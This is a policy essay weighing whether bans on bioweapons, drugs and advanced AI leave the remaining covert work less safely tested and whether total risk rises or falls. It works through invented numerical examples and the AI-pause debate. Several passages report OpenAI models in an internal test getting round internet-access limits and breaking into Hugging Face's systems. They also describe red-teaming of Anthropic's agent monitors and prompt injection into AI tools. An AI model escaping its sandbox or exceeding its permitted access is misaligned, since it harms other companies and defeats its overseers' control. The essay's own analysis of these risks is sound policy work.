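# Does restricting a dangerous technology make what is still built less safely tested?

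## What counts as restriction and safety testing, and how to compare the risks

When a government bans a dangerous line of research, most of the laboratories doing it stop, and a few may carry on in secret. People have argued about whether restrictions on weapons and drugs make the world safer, and since 2023 they have argued about the same question for artificial intelligence (AI). The laboratories that stop can no longer cause an accident, but those that carry on have no inspectors or outside colleagues to check their work, and they may take risks that nobody would have allowed in the open. Which effect is larger depends on what exactly the rule forbids, who was testing the work before, and what would have happened without the rule.

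### Kinds of restriction

A restriction is any rule that forbids, pauses, classifies or limits work on a technology. The strictest kind is a prohibition, which makes the work illegal. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 26 March 1975, agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and each must stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reports in *Biological Weapons Convention* that 189 states have joined. Peaceful work on the same microbes stays legal, and members promise to exchange equipment and information for it. After a prohibition, then, related lawful work can continue, and so can covert programmes, which are projects whose owners hide their existence or purpose from outsiders.

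A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause in funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a pathogen more able to cause disease. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* explains. Because it applied only to federal funding, it did not restrict laboratories using private or foreign funds.

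*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, by Matthew Barnett, lists the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research among the moratoria that governments quickly lifted. It lists the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963, among those that lasted. The 2014 pause may no longer belong on the first list, since the US government has now shut down "dangerous" gain-of-function work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*.

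Classification is state secrecy over work that may be legal. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of their nuclear material. The people who build American warheads break no law, but they cannot discuss the work with an outside engineer. The 1954 version of the act added a second category for military information, which includes the safety and storage of the weapons. The secrecy therefore covers facts that an outsider would need to judge whether a weapon is safe.

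An export control limits what a country's firms may supply abroad but does not restrict work at home. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued one for advanced AI chips. BIS (2026) explained that buyers could get round the existing controls by remotely renting chips in data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence for chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, among them Malaysia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. The rule responds to displacement, the movement of restricted work to another place, another owner or greater secrecy.

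The mildest kind of restriction, a limit on release, governs who may receive a finished product but allows development to continue. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 includes such a limit, which would require federal approval before advanced AI systems are deployed. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would also permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and place a moratorium on the most advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules. People for and against "the ban" in such a bill may be arguing about different parts of it. The approval rule alone would leave a large gap because it would not cover what a company does with a model internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026)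 describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* how OpenAI's models got round limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Who does the testing

Safety testing means checks meant to find how a product or experiment could cause harm before it does. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists evaluations, which measure what a model can do on a set task; red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and look for weaknesses; audits; and trials under real conditions. It warns against reading much into a clean result, because tests often miss faults, especially when testers have little access or few resources. In secret work, a few testers who see only part of a project can truthfully report that they found nothing wrong with something dangerous.

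The builder of a product knows it best, but also gains most if it passes a safety test. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that self-evaluation by AI developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety" because of commercial incentives, evaluator bias and long gaps between tests. That is too strong if it means that builders' own tests catch nothing, but there is good evidence that outsiders find problems builders have missed. In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

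Outside oversight is review by people who do not answer to the project. Independent researchers can provide it only as far as the builder gives them access. For example, when the safety groups METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and could not question the model involved.

Regulators can require outside inspection, as they do at nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants, which all have official inspectors on the premises. In American biology, a committee at each university or company reviews that institution's own risky experiments, so the reviewers are only partly outsiders. The NIH, which funds most public biomedical research in the US, published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) that would extend the rules behind these committees from genetic engineering to all biological hazards.

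Users also test a product, because they report faults that appear only in ordinary use, which no check before release can fully imitate. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted more than ninety organisations where attackers inserted malicious instructions into working AI tools during 2025. But legal products often get little monitoring after launch. Only 9% of the AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring their performance in use.

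When a project goes underground, it loses the regulator, the independent researchers and most of its users, leaving the builder to test it. How much less safe it becomes depends on how much testing those other people were doing. The loss is large in a field with resident inspectors, and much smaller where the builder was already checking its own work.

### Two claims and twenty projects

Objections to bans often treat two claims as one. The first is that work that continues despite a restriction gets less testing than it would in the open. The second is that the restriction raises total risk, meaning the expected harm from all the work, open and secret. The first claim can be true while the second is false, as a small invented example can show.

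Suppose twenty projects work on a dangerous technology. Eighteen are careful, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year. Two are careless, and each has a 10% chance. The expected number of accidents a year is 18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.38, a little more than one every three years. The average chance per project is 0.38 ÷ 20, or 1.9%.

When a ban comes in, the eighteen careful projects obey it and the two careless ones continue in secret, as careless as before. The expected number of accidents falls by roughly half, to 0.20. But the average chance of an accident per project rises from 1.9% to 10%, so someone who looked only at the remaining projects might conclude that the ban had backfired.

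This jump is a composition effect. Average safety falls because careful people stop, though nobody who continues becomes less careful. Seat-belt laws can have a similar effect. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in a National Academies report on tobacco, cites research suggesting that unsafe drivers are the least likely to start wearing a seat belt when the law first requires it. The people still unbelted after such a law would then be worse drivers, on average, than the unbelted people before it, without the law having made anyone drive worse.

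A composition effect on its own adds no accidents. For the ban to raise total risk, something else has to change.

| Situation | Projects running | Average chance per project | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 18 at 1%, 2 at 10% | 1.9% | 0.38 |
| Ban, careless two unchanged | 2 at 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Ban, careless two get worse | 2 at 19% | 19% | 0.38 |
| Ban, four careful projects also hide | 2 at 10%, 4 at 5% | 6.7% | 0.40 |

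If only the two careless projects continue, secrecy would have to nearly double their accident rate, to more than 19% each, before the ban did net harm. The ban could also do net harm if careful projects went underground, but they too would have to become more dangerous, because all eighteen at their old accident rate would only bring the total back to 0.38. Four of them at 5% each are enough, as the last row shows. The average project in that row is safer than under the simple ban, but the total is higher, so neither a rise nor a fall in the average shows which way the total moved.

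The severity of accidents matters as well as their number. Outsiders may learn late of an accident in a hidden laboratory, so help may come late. If each secret accident did 1.9 times the harm of an open one, the simple ban would not reduce total harm. If secret accidents were both 1.4 times as frequent and 1.4 times as harmful, that would be just enough to make the ban increase total harm.

Drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, whom the National Academies cite, calculate total harm as the harmfulness of each use, times the intensity of use per user, times the number of users. For laboratories, the equivalent terms are the harm of an accident, the yearly accident rate of a project and the number of projects. A ban aims to reduce the number of projects, but a change in one term can change the others. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars took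 enough extra risks to cancel the benefit. Later research found that drivers did speed more, but that the safer cars still saved lives on balance. One estimate is that air bags cut road deaths by 14% to 26%. Cars are very different from weapons laboratories, and the National Academies chapter cautions that theory alone can seldom show in advance whether a policy will reduce harm.

For dangerous technologies, the terms could interact if careful developers also make other people's work safer. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, worries about badly drafted AI rules that amount to an "honor system". People who care about the risks would drop out of AI development while less concerned people raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind. Part of that is the composition effect, which is harmless in itself. The rest is a claim that careful developers were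 working out safety methods that less careful ones could copy. If so, their departure pushes the 10% up.

### What would have happened otherwise

So far the example has compared accidents under the ban with accidents the year before. The right comparison is with the accidents that would have happened without the ban, and the two baselines can differ greatly. If the field was about to double in size with the same mix of projects, there would have been 0.76 accidents a year without a ban. A ban that raised the accident risk of the two careless projects to 30% each would leave 0.60. Accidents would have risen from 0.38 to 0.60 a year after the ban, but the world would still be safer than it would have been without it.

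A ban can also stop careful projects without reducing accidents. Suppose that, without the ban, the two careless projects would have adopted the methods of the other eighteen and cut their own risk to 1%. Twenty projects at 1% would give 0.20 accidents a year, the same as with the ban.

We can't observe what would have happened without a ban, so every estimate of it rests on an argument about trends or a comparison with another place or period. Both sides of the comparison also have to be realistic. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* rightly separates the ideal pause from the one governments would actually adopt. Similarly, the open work that a ban displaces should be judged by the testing it actually received, which was often patchy.

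Accident records are a poor guide to these risks because secret projects do not publish theirs and serious accidents are rare. At 0.38 accidents a year, the unrestricted field would average 3.8 a decade, and at 0.20 a year the average would be two. By chance alone, the unrestricted field would have two or fewer in about one decade out of four. Ten years with few accidents after a ban, or a single disaster, would therefore be weak evidence of whether the ban changed the risk.

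Much of the disagreement about restrictions can be described in terms of these quantities. Belrose and others who think bans make the remaining work less safe expect hidden projects to neglect safety so badly that total risk rises. Supporters of bans can accept that the remaining work is tested less and still argue that total risk falls, because so much less work is done. Others blame secrecy rather than the restriction itself, and argue that restricted work can stay open to inspectors, who could bring the 10% down.

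## The view that bans make the remaining work less safe

People who expect bans to backfire think builders make a technology safe through trial and correction. A laboratory tests its product, outsiders notice faults that the builders missed, and the next version is better. A ban that stopped everyone would end the danger, but these critics expect some of the work to continue without the people who used to catch its mistakes. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that engineers need this feedback because nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try. They have to see how it behaves, choose a correction and apply it in time.

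### Six ways a ban could reduce safety

Careful people are the most likely to obey a ban. A researcher who worries about accidents probably also takes the law seriously, and will find other work when the ban comes in. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious AI researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, some of them working remotely. Voluntary restraint has the same weakness. In 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading AI laboratories coordinate a pause but warned, according to a summary by Fudan University, that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. These are examples of the composition effect, which can also make an individual project less careful. If the cautious half of the staff resigns and the project carries on, it is run by less careful people, even though none of them has changed.

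A hidden laboratory also cannot have outsiders look for its mistakes, as METR's tester did for Anthropic. Even if its scientists are as conscientious as ever, this makes a given project less safe to the extent that reviewers would have found problems. A state can make up part of the loss by sending in security-cleared experts from another agency, but a criminal group can't. Legal work can suffer too. In a 2026 working paper on when to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work from the civilian into the military sector. He thinks this may lead to less transparency and "perhaps less competent alignment efforts", meaning efforts to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

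Under a ban, reporting an accident may mean confessing to a crime. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, violators would face 20 years in prison, according to a social media post reproduced in Gary Marcus's *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill as too sweeping. If a laboratory breaking such a law lost control of an experiment, its staff would risk prison by calling for help. Staying silent would delay help, and other laboratories could repeat the mistake.

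Open disclosure helps testers learn from failures. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) argues that testers should use what they learned from the Hugging Face break-in to build better test environments, which they can do because OpenAI published an account of it. But legal developers don't report everything either. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that incidents may go unreported even under the European Union's rules, and points to two from 2026, one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. A ban can suppress only the reports that firms would otherwise have made.

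A ban makes safety knowledge and trained people harder to get. A hidden laboratory can still read what others publish, but it can't advertise for a safety officer, and it will have less to read if the ban covers publication. Legal research may slow down as well. Belrose predicted that safety researchers would need government approval, because their work might also make AI more capable, and that the wait would hold them back as the US Food and Drug Administration holds back medical research. *Combating illicit fentanyl* discusses a similar concern in drug law, that scientists may need a separate permit for each chemical relative of fentanyl when a government bans them all at once. With less safety knowledge, both hidden and lawful projects can take less care.

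Each month of testing gives a supplier or unhappy employee more time to talk, so a project that breaks a ban in secret has a reason to skip tests and finish quickly. It also has a reason to be careful, because an accident could expose it. Which reason is stronger probably depends on whether outsiders would notice an accident, since a project that could hide its accidents would have little reason to slow down.

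Regulators also lose contact with the work under a ban. A regulator who licenses and inspects a whole field learns which laboratories are dangerous and whom to call in an emergency. Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026) argues for this sort of reason that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. If only the United States stopped, he expects computing power, money and talent to regroup abroad, out of reach of democratic control. He would rather have governments collect safety reports, protect whistleblowers and build a closely overseen market for independent assessors, which requires developers whom officials can find. Losing contact matters less, though, where the regulator knew little to begin with.

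Past bans can test these mechanisms only if each one predicts something that could turn out false.

| Mechanism | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people leave | Safety-minded staff quit, and those who stay had worse records before the ban | The same people carry on with the same habits |
| No outside review | Outside experts find serious faults soon after they gain access | Open projects of the same period had the same faults |
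| Accidents become confessions | Projects deny accidents, and doctors and neighbours learn of them late | Legal projects conceal accidents just as often |
| Knowledge and staff are scarce | Hidden projects repeat mistakes that published work had explained | Their staff trained in open laboratories and follow normal practice |
| Speed pays | Managers cut tests when they fear inspection | Open projects with commercial or military deadlines cut as many |
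| Regulators lose contact | Officials cannot locate or count the projects after the ban | Officials could not do so before it |

Most entries in the last column compare hidden projects with open ones, because bad habits in a secret laboratory are weak evidence about the effect of secrecy if its open rivals had them too.

### The iron law of prohibition

The best-known argument of this kind comes from drug policy. In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, proposed an "iron law of prohibition", which he summed up as "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs". The economist Mark Thornton (1991), writing for the Cato Institute, gives a fuller version, arguing that banned drugs and drinks become stronger and vary more in strength, and that sellers adulterate them with unknown or dangerous substances.

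Thornton argues that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling something illegal, and that bulky goods are harder to hide. Suppose a litre of beer costs $1 and a litre of spirits, with eight times the alcohol, costs $8, so that alcohol costs the same in either form. If smuggling adds $10 to every litre, the beer costs $11 and the spirits $18, which makes alcohol nearly five times as expensive in beer as in spirits. Prices moved this way during America's alcohol ban. By Thornton's figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%.

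Fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, is a modern case. In British Columbia it has appeared in more than 85% of drug-poisoning deaths since 2018 and has largely replaced heroin. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* calls this a prime example of the iron law. Some of the other evidence concerns users switching to another drug, which doesn't require sellers to make the banned one stronger. After the UK banned new synthetic stimulants as a class, users appear to have gone back to cocaine, and cocaine turned up in many more deaths, according to *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*. The timing only suggests a link, because cocaine deaths could have risen for other reasons.

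The prediction that bans make drugs more potent doesn't apply well to laboratories. Smugglers concentrate drugs because customers pay for the effect, not the weight. A covert weapons programme has no such customers, and having to hide buildings, deliveries and staff may keep it small. A small programme may do less damage than the large open one it replaced.

Thornton's point about detection does apply to technology. A project that is trying to stay hidden will cut whatever attracts attention, and safety testing often does, because it can require extra staff, special equipment and outsiders who ask questions. The project therefore has a reason to drop testing, much as smugglers avoid bulky products. Quality would probably also vary more, because nobody enforces a common standard. The iron law thus predicts less testing and more uneven work under a ban, but it gives no general reason to expect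 more powerful products.

AI may be a partial exception. Developers who could not use huge data centres would have more reason to look for ways to get more capability from each chip, much as smugglers have reason to fit more alcohol into each crate.

### The argument applied to AI

Belrose assumed that a pause would bind only some Western countries. She predicted that illegal laboratories would appear in those countries and train their models on hardware abroad to escape detection. These laboratories, she wrote, would "presumably put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones". She offered no evidence for this, although the mechanisms above give reasons to expect it. The remote renting that prompted the November 2026 chip rule gives some support to her prediction about foreign hardware, but it doesn't show that developers who escape a rule test less afterwards.

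She also expected a pause to harm legal safety research. Researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and would lose the feedback that stronger models provide. She compared this to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and produced theories that she thinks have aged badly. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because researchers could still have experimented on GPT-4 during a pause, and nobody had such a model before 2020.

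Belrose argues that hardware progress during a pause could make AI development less safe once the pause ends. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would double four times during a ten-year pause, making the chips 16 times better value. Developers could then make a sudden jump in capability, with less time to test each step, even if every company had obeyed the ban.

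One reader objected that Belrose had attacked a straw man, a temporary pause by some countries, when her opponents wanted a stop-gap on the way to international regulation. Another participant couldn't see the difference, but the two proposals do differ, at least for the mechanisms that depend on outside oversight, because an international agreement could provide inspectors.

In 2025 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a ban on developing advanced AI and on publishing AI research. Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that a ban could let an underground laboratory reach superintelligence first, which it has little chance of doing while the large companies are still developing AI. The ban on publication would cut that laboratory off from new safety research. Companies might also race harder in the months before the ban, seeing it as no less a threat than a competitor's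 victory.

These critics accepted that the argument has less force for anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain anyway. As an invented example, suppose that without a ban the open companies are sure to build superintelligence, and that it ends in disaster 40% of the time. An underground laboratory's version would do so 70% of the time. With the ban, the chance of disaster is 70% multiplied by the chance that the laboratory succeeds, so the ban raises the risk only if its chance of success is above 57% (0.40 ÷ 0.70). If the open companies' version would instead end in disaster 95% of the time, the laboratory would need a better than 95% chance of success for the ban to raise the risk, even if its version always ended in disaster.

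A careless underground laboratory makes the ban backfire only if it is likely to succeed, and the people arguing on LessWrong disagreed mainly about whether it would be. If superintelligence needs enormous resources, stopping the large companies stops most of the danger, but if a small group could build it cheaply, the ban favours people who are secretive and willing to break rules.

By August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, some observers thought a pause fairly likely, and the debate turned to incentives. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, an alignment researcher at Anima Labs who opposes one. antra mainly argues that a hidden AI system can work for its owner every day, whereas a state gains little from a weapon of mass destruction unless others know about it. The reward for breaking an agreement is therefore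 very large, and antra doubts that any limit on training could last more than three or four years without defection. A serious threat of regulation would also raise the black-market price of chips and scatter them.

A further problem came up in the comments. Any safety method researchers found during the pause would protect people from hidden laboratories only if those laboratories adopted it, so it would have to be cheap and convincing to people already breaking the rules. An opponent answered that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre. The reply was that better model designs need only billions of dollars and many megawatts, which a developer could conceal. The supporter of the pause became more wary of a hasty one but still wanted to keep the option of pausing.

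American policy institutes have put more weight on learning through use. Koopman and Frazier (2026) of the Abundance Institute, which favours rapid technological progress, write that "safety improved through deployment, not despite it" and that nobody can design institutions for a technology they have frozen. Londoño says that a pause would also let attackers catch up with the people defending computer systems. These arguments don't depend on hidden laboratories, but they assume that the important lessons come from systems in wide use, whereas the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

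### Testing the premises

The argument that bans make the remaining work less safe assumes that some work continues. Bostrom expects a prohibition without tight global enforcement to have "selection effects", with development surviving only in covert programmes and the least cooperative states. His critics reply that cheating and displacement are ways a pause can fail, so they don't count against a pause that works. That is logically fair, but a government can only attempt a pause, and it has to consider how the attempt might fail. Leicht thinks the most likely American version would be a compromise, which might hinder the release of new models without restricting development inside companies.

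For the argument to hold, the remaining work must also get less testing than it would have had in the open, and people who make the argument often overestimate how well open work is tested. Londoño himself explains that Anthropic and Meta accidentally gave models internet access during tests designed to run without it. Both were legal, well-funded companies. A pause can also improve testing. One reply to antra was that researchers could keep experimenting with existing models without pressure to release the next product. Despite his worries, Bostrom thinks a short pause could be especially useful after a very capable system exists and before its developer deploys it widely, because the extra time would go into testing that system. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own head start for precautions, since this needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor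 catches up.

It is harder to judge whether safety research would stall. A commenter on the August exchange asked whether several years of experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could have produced methods that would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, limiting capability would do little harm to safety research. Otherwise, Belrose is right that researchers need stronger models, but methods developed on one generation of AI may then fail on the next, and the commenter would have almost no hope of aligning superintelligence at the first attempt, with or without a pause.

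Finally, the critics' argument works only if the loss of safety outweighs the reduction in the number of projects, as the example of the twenty projects showed. None of these critics estimates how much more dangerous a real project becomes when it goes into hiding. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues instead that badly designed AI rules will mostly slow development more than intended, which she considers a tiny harm compared with that of regulating too little. Her argument holds if mistakes in the rules cause delay, but it is much weaker if they move the work somewhere less visible.

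Legislators could also write a ban to reduce some of these dangers. Protecting people who report accidents from prosecution would make them more willing to come forward, and keeping safety research and its publication legal would help preserve knowledge. A law could do much less to stop careful people from being the first to leave the field.

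## The view that bans lower total risk even if the remaining work is tested less

People who favour bans can accept that careful staff leave first and that hidden laboratories test less, and still expect total risk to fall, because a project that has to hide is usually smaller, slower and poorer than an open one, and learns little from others. In the twenty-project example, a ban that tripled the risk of the two careless projects would raise accidents from 0.38 to 0.60 a year. The ban would still reduce total harm if the average hidden accident did less than about 63% of the damage of an open one (0.38 ÷ 0.60). Accidents at a small, poorly equipped laboratory might well stay below that figure, although delays in getting help would make them worse.

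### How secrecy weakens a project

The best evidence comes from biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares those two programmes with three smaller ones, in Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concludes that all five achieved far less than their money and equipment would suggest, largely because of how their leaders organised the work.

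Her argument starts from tacit knowledge, the skill that people cannot fully write down and have to learn by working beside someone who has it. In their discussion of the book in *H-Diplo*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) mention a virus study that needed ten years of preparation and four of research by a large team, and filled eight journal pages. Nobody could repeat such work from the article alone. A programme therefore needs people who stay for years and talk freely to each other, and secrecy makes both harder. In Iraq and South Africa, managers chose staff for loyalty over competence and arranged the work to avoid detection. Aum Shinrikyo lost skills when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

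The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. After two decades and enormous spending, it still had no weapons that used genetically engineered microbes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this partly to secrecy, but also to political interference, scattered teams and poor coordination.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and most analysts regret that it drove the remaining programmes underground, where they are harder to find. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts this as one of the convention's strengths, because hiding a programme damages its science. In her earlier article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found the same organisational obstacles in small programmes as in large ones, and argued that they seriously hinder covert programmes because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge.

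Five cases can't show how much of the damage secrecy did on its own. The American programme did not have to hide from a treaty, yet after almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the military either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to divided management and unreliable support. South Africa's programme was completely free from political and military control, and she writes that its director used that freedom for personal gain. Some of the Soviet failure would probably have happened without secrecy too.

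A shortage of experienced colleagues can stop a programme from building what it wants, but it can also cause accidents. A hidden laboratory may therefore be less productive and more dangerous per experiment, and the case for the ban depends on the lower productivity outweighing the added danger.

### Underground AI research

In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant objected that a pause would move the work underground and make safety research much harder. Another replied that this would be wonderful, because the danger comes mostly from thousands of researchers who are free to work together. This second participant argued that each discovery depends on knowing the one before it, so a group that can't publish its result leaves every other group a step behind. The same person wanted to stop underground teams from selling services or raising money from investors, and thought that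 safety researchers gained little from their present contact with the companies.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a dangerous technology needs thirty discoveries, made in sequence, and each of ten groups makes one a year on average. If they publish immediately, the field makes ten a year and finishes in three years. If they can't communicate, each group needs thirty years on average to make all thirty itself, and even the fastest would probably need more than twenty. A late ban causes less delay. If researchers had already published twenty-five of the discoveries, an isolated group would need only about five years to make the rest.

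On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an underground network might share results, but they predict that research would slow down a lot if it were illegal.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They want every country to join because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

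The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared, monitored site. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, medical tools and self-driving cars from the limits.

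The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working.

These terms would slow a hidden project directly. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a group that stayed just under the chip limit would need about two years for a run of 10²⁴, at least until better algorithms reduced the computation required.

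In the LessWrong exchange *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a defender of the ban responds to the criticism that it would create secret projects by arguing that they are more likely today, when there are few controls. A ban would make them rarer, though a badly designed one might raise the chance that one of them reaches superintelligence first. If a ban halved the number of secret projects but doubled each one's chance of success, the total chance of a secret success would stay roughly the same, so enforcement has to limit the resources of hidden projects as well as their number.

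Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the number would fall. A government that expects inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre before they arrive, and the United States and China might each keep back some chips and a few top scientists. Scher admits that small data centres would be hard to find and the research restrictions hard to verify. Both would be harder if AI systems were doing most of the research, since inspectors could no longer track the work by tracking people.

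Whether governments would cheat on a ban depends partly on what they believe about the technology. Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Scher calls superintelligence self-destructive, unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage. But a leader who expects to control the system has no such reason to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a few governments to remain unconvinced, and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls for monitoring and enforcement to make evasion difficult and costly.

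### Failures that nobody can learn from

Another reason the treaty's supporters care less about lost testing is that trial and correction works only when people survive the failures and can see what went wrong. Scher and colleagues think that the hardest problems with AI will appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Soares also argues, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, that there would be no second try. Developers also can't reliably tell why a model made a choice, so a dangerous fault may not show up in a test. In his talk, Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, and concludes that the driver should brake now.

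On this view, reducing the number of attempts matters more than testing each one better. If twenty attempts to build something each have a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing that halved the risk of each attempt would lower this to 40%. A ban that left only two hidden attempts, each with double the original risk, at 10%, would lower it to 19%. The ban would do worse than better testing only if each hidden attempt had a risk above 22%.

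The comparison of total risk changes if people can survive the technology's failures. Every later project can then learn from an early accident, so without a ban the risk per attempt keeps falling. A ban that stops this learning therefore loses more than it did in the example.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that testing would protect people even if it revealed a problem. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they take the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters as signs that institutions will tolerate about three delays and then go ahead. They expect an international AI project to do the same after a third failed safety test. Two accidents are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a good reason to consider whether anyone would be willing to act on test results, since testing helps only if someone is.

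The premise about unsurvivable failures is the most disputed part of the argument. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central claim unproven, because nobody has settled how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If weaker systems fail first in serious but limited ways, developers could learn a great deal before a failure could be unsurvivable.

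The premise also applies to few technologies. Scher and colleagues themselves say that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies and that superintelligence is an exception. For drugs, most chemicals and ordinary laboratory work, people can survive failures and investigate them, so the case for a ban depends on hidden work being small and slow.

### When hidden work is neither small nor harmless

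Some harms don't depend on the size of the project that causes them. A contagious virus could start the same epidemic from a small laboratory as from a large institute, and in that case an accident kept secret would do at least as much damage as one made public. Small groups can also switch to a different kind of weapon. Aum Shinrikyo failed in its work on biological weapons but released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In AI, one participant in the LessWrong exchange argued that isolation is less of a handicap now that small teams can build on models whose weights anyone can download.

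Well-funded states can also create a research community that works in secret. The ban's defender on LessWrong pointed out that a great deal of classified research already exists, on subjects as abstract as game theory, and that access to it is a perk of some government jobs. The defender meant to reassure readers that safety research could continue in secret, but a state could develop the forbidden technology the same way. In the example of the thirty discoveries, a state that brought five of the ten groups together would finish in six years instead of thirty.

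The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked in secret and succeeded quickly. Alexander Montgomery, a reviewer in the discussion that Eden and colleagues published, credits its scientific leader, Robert Oppenheimer, with minimizing bureaucracy and getting separate teams to work together. The project had wartime money and broke no treaty, so it had less need to scatter its people than a state violating one. But it shows that researchers can hide their work from outsiders and still share it among themselves.

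Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet case is less reassuring than her conclusion. By Eden's account, the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria after it signed the convention. Another reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objects that the programme, even while struggling, came close to killing tens of thousands of Soviet citizens in a 1979 leak. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident with an unfinished product, and that she counts only working, deliverable weapons. That is a reasonable measure of military success, but people living downwind are in danger long before a weapon works. Secrecy seems to have kept Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo from getting far, but the Soviet programme was large despite the waste that secrecy caused.

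The record probably exaggerates how often covert programmes fail, because it would leave out any small, disciplined programme that nobody discovered.

### Evidence that would refute the view

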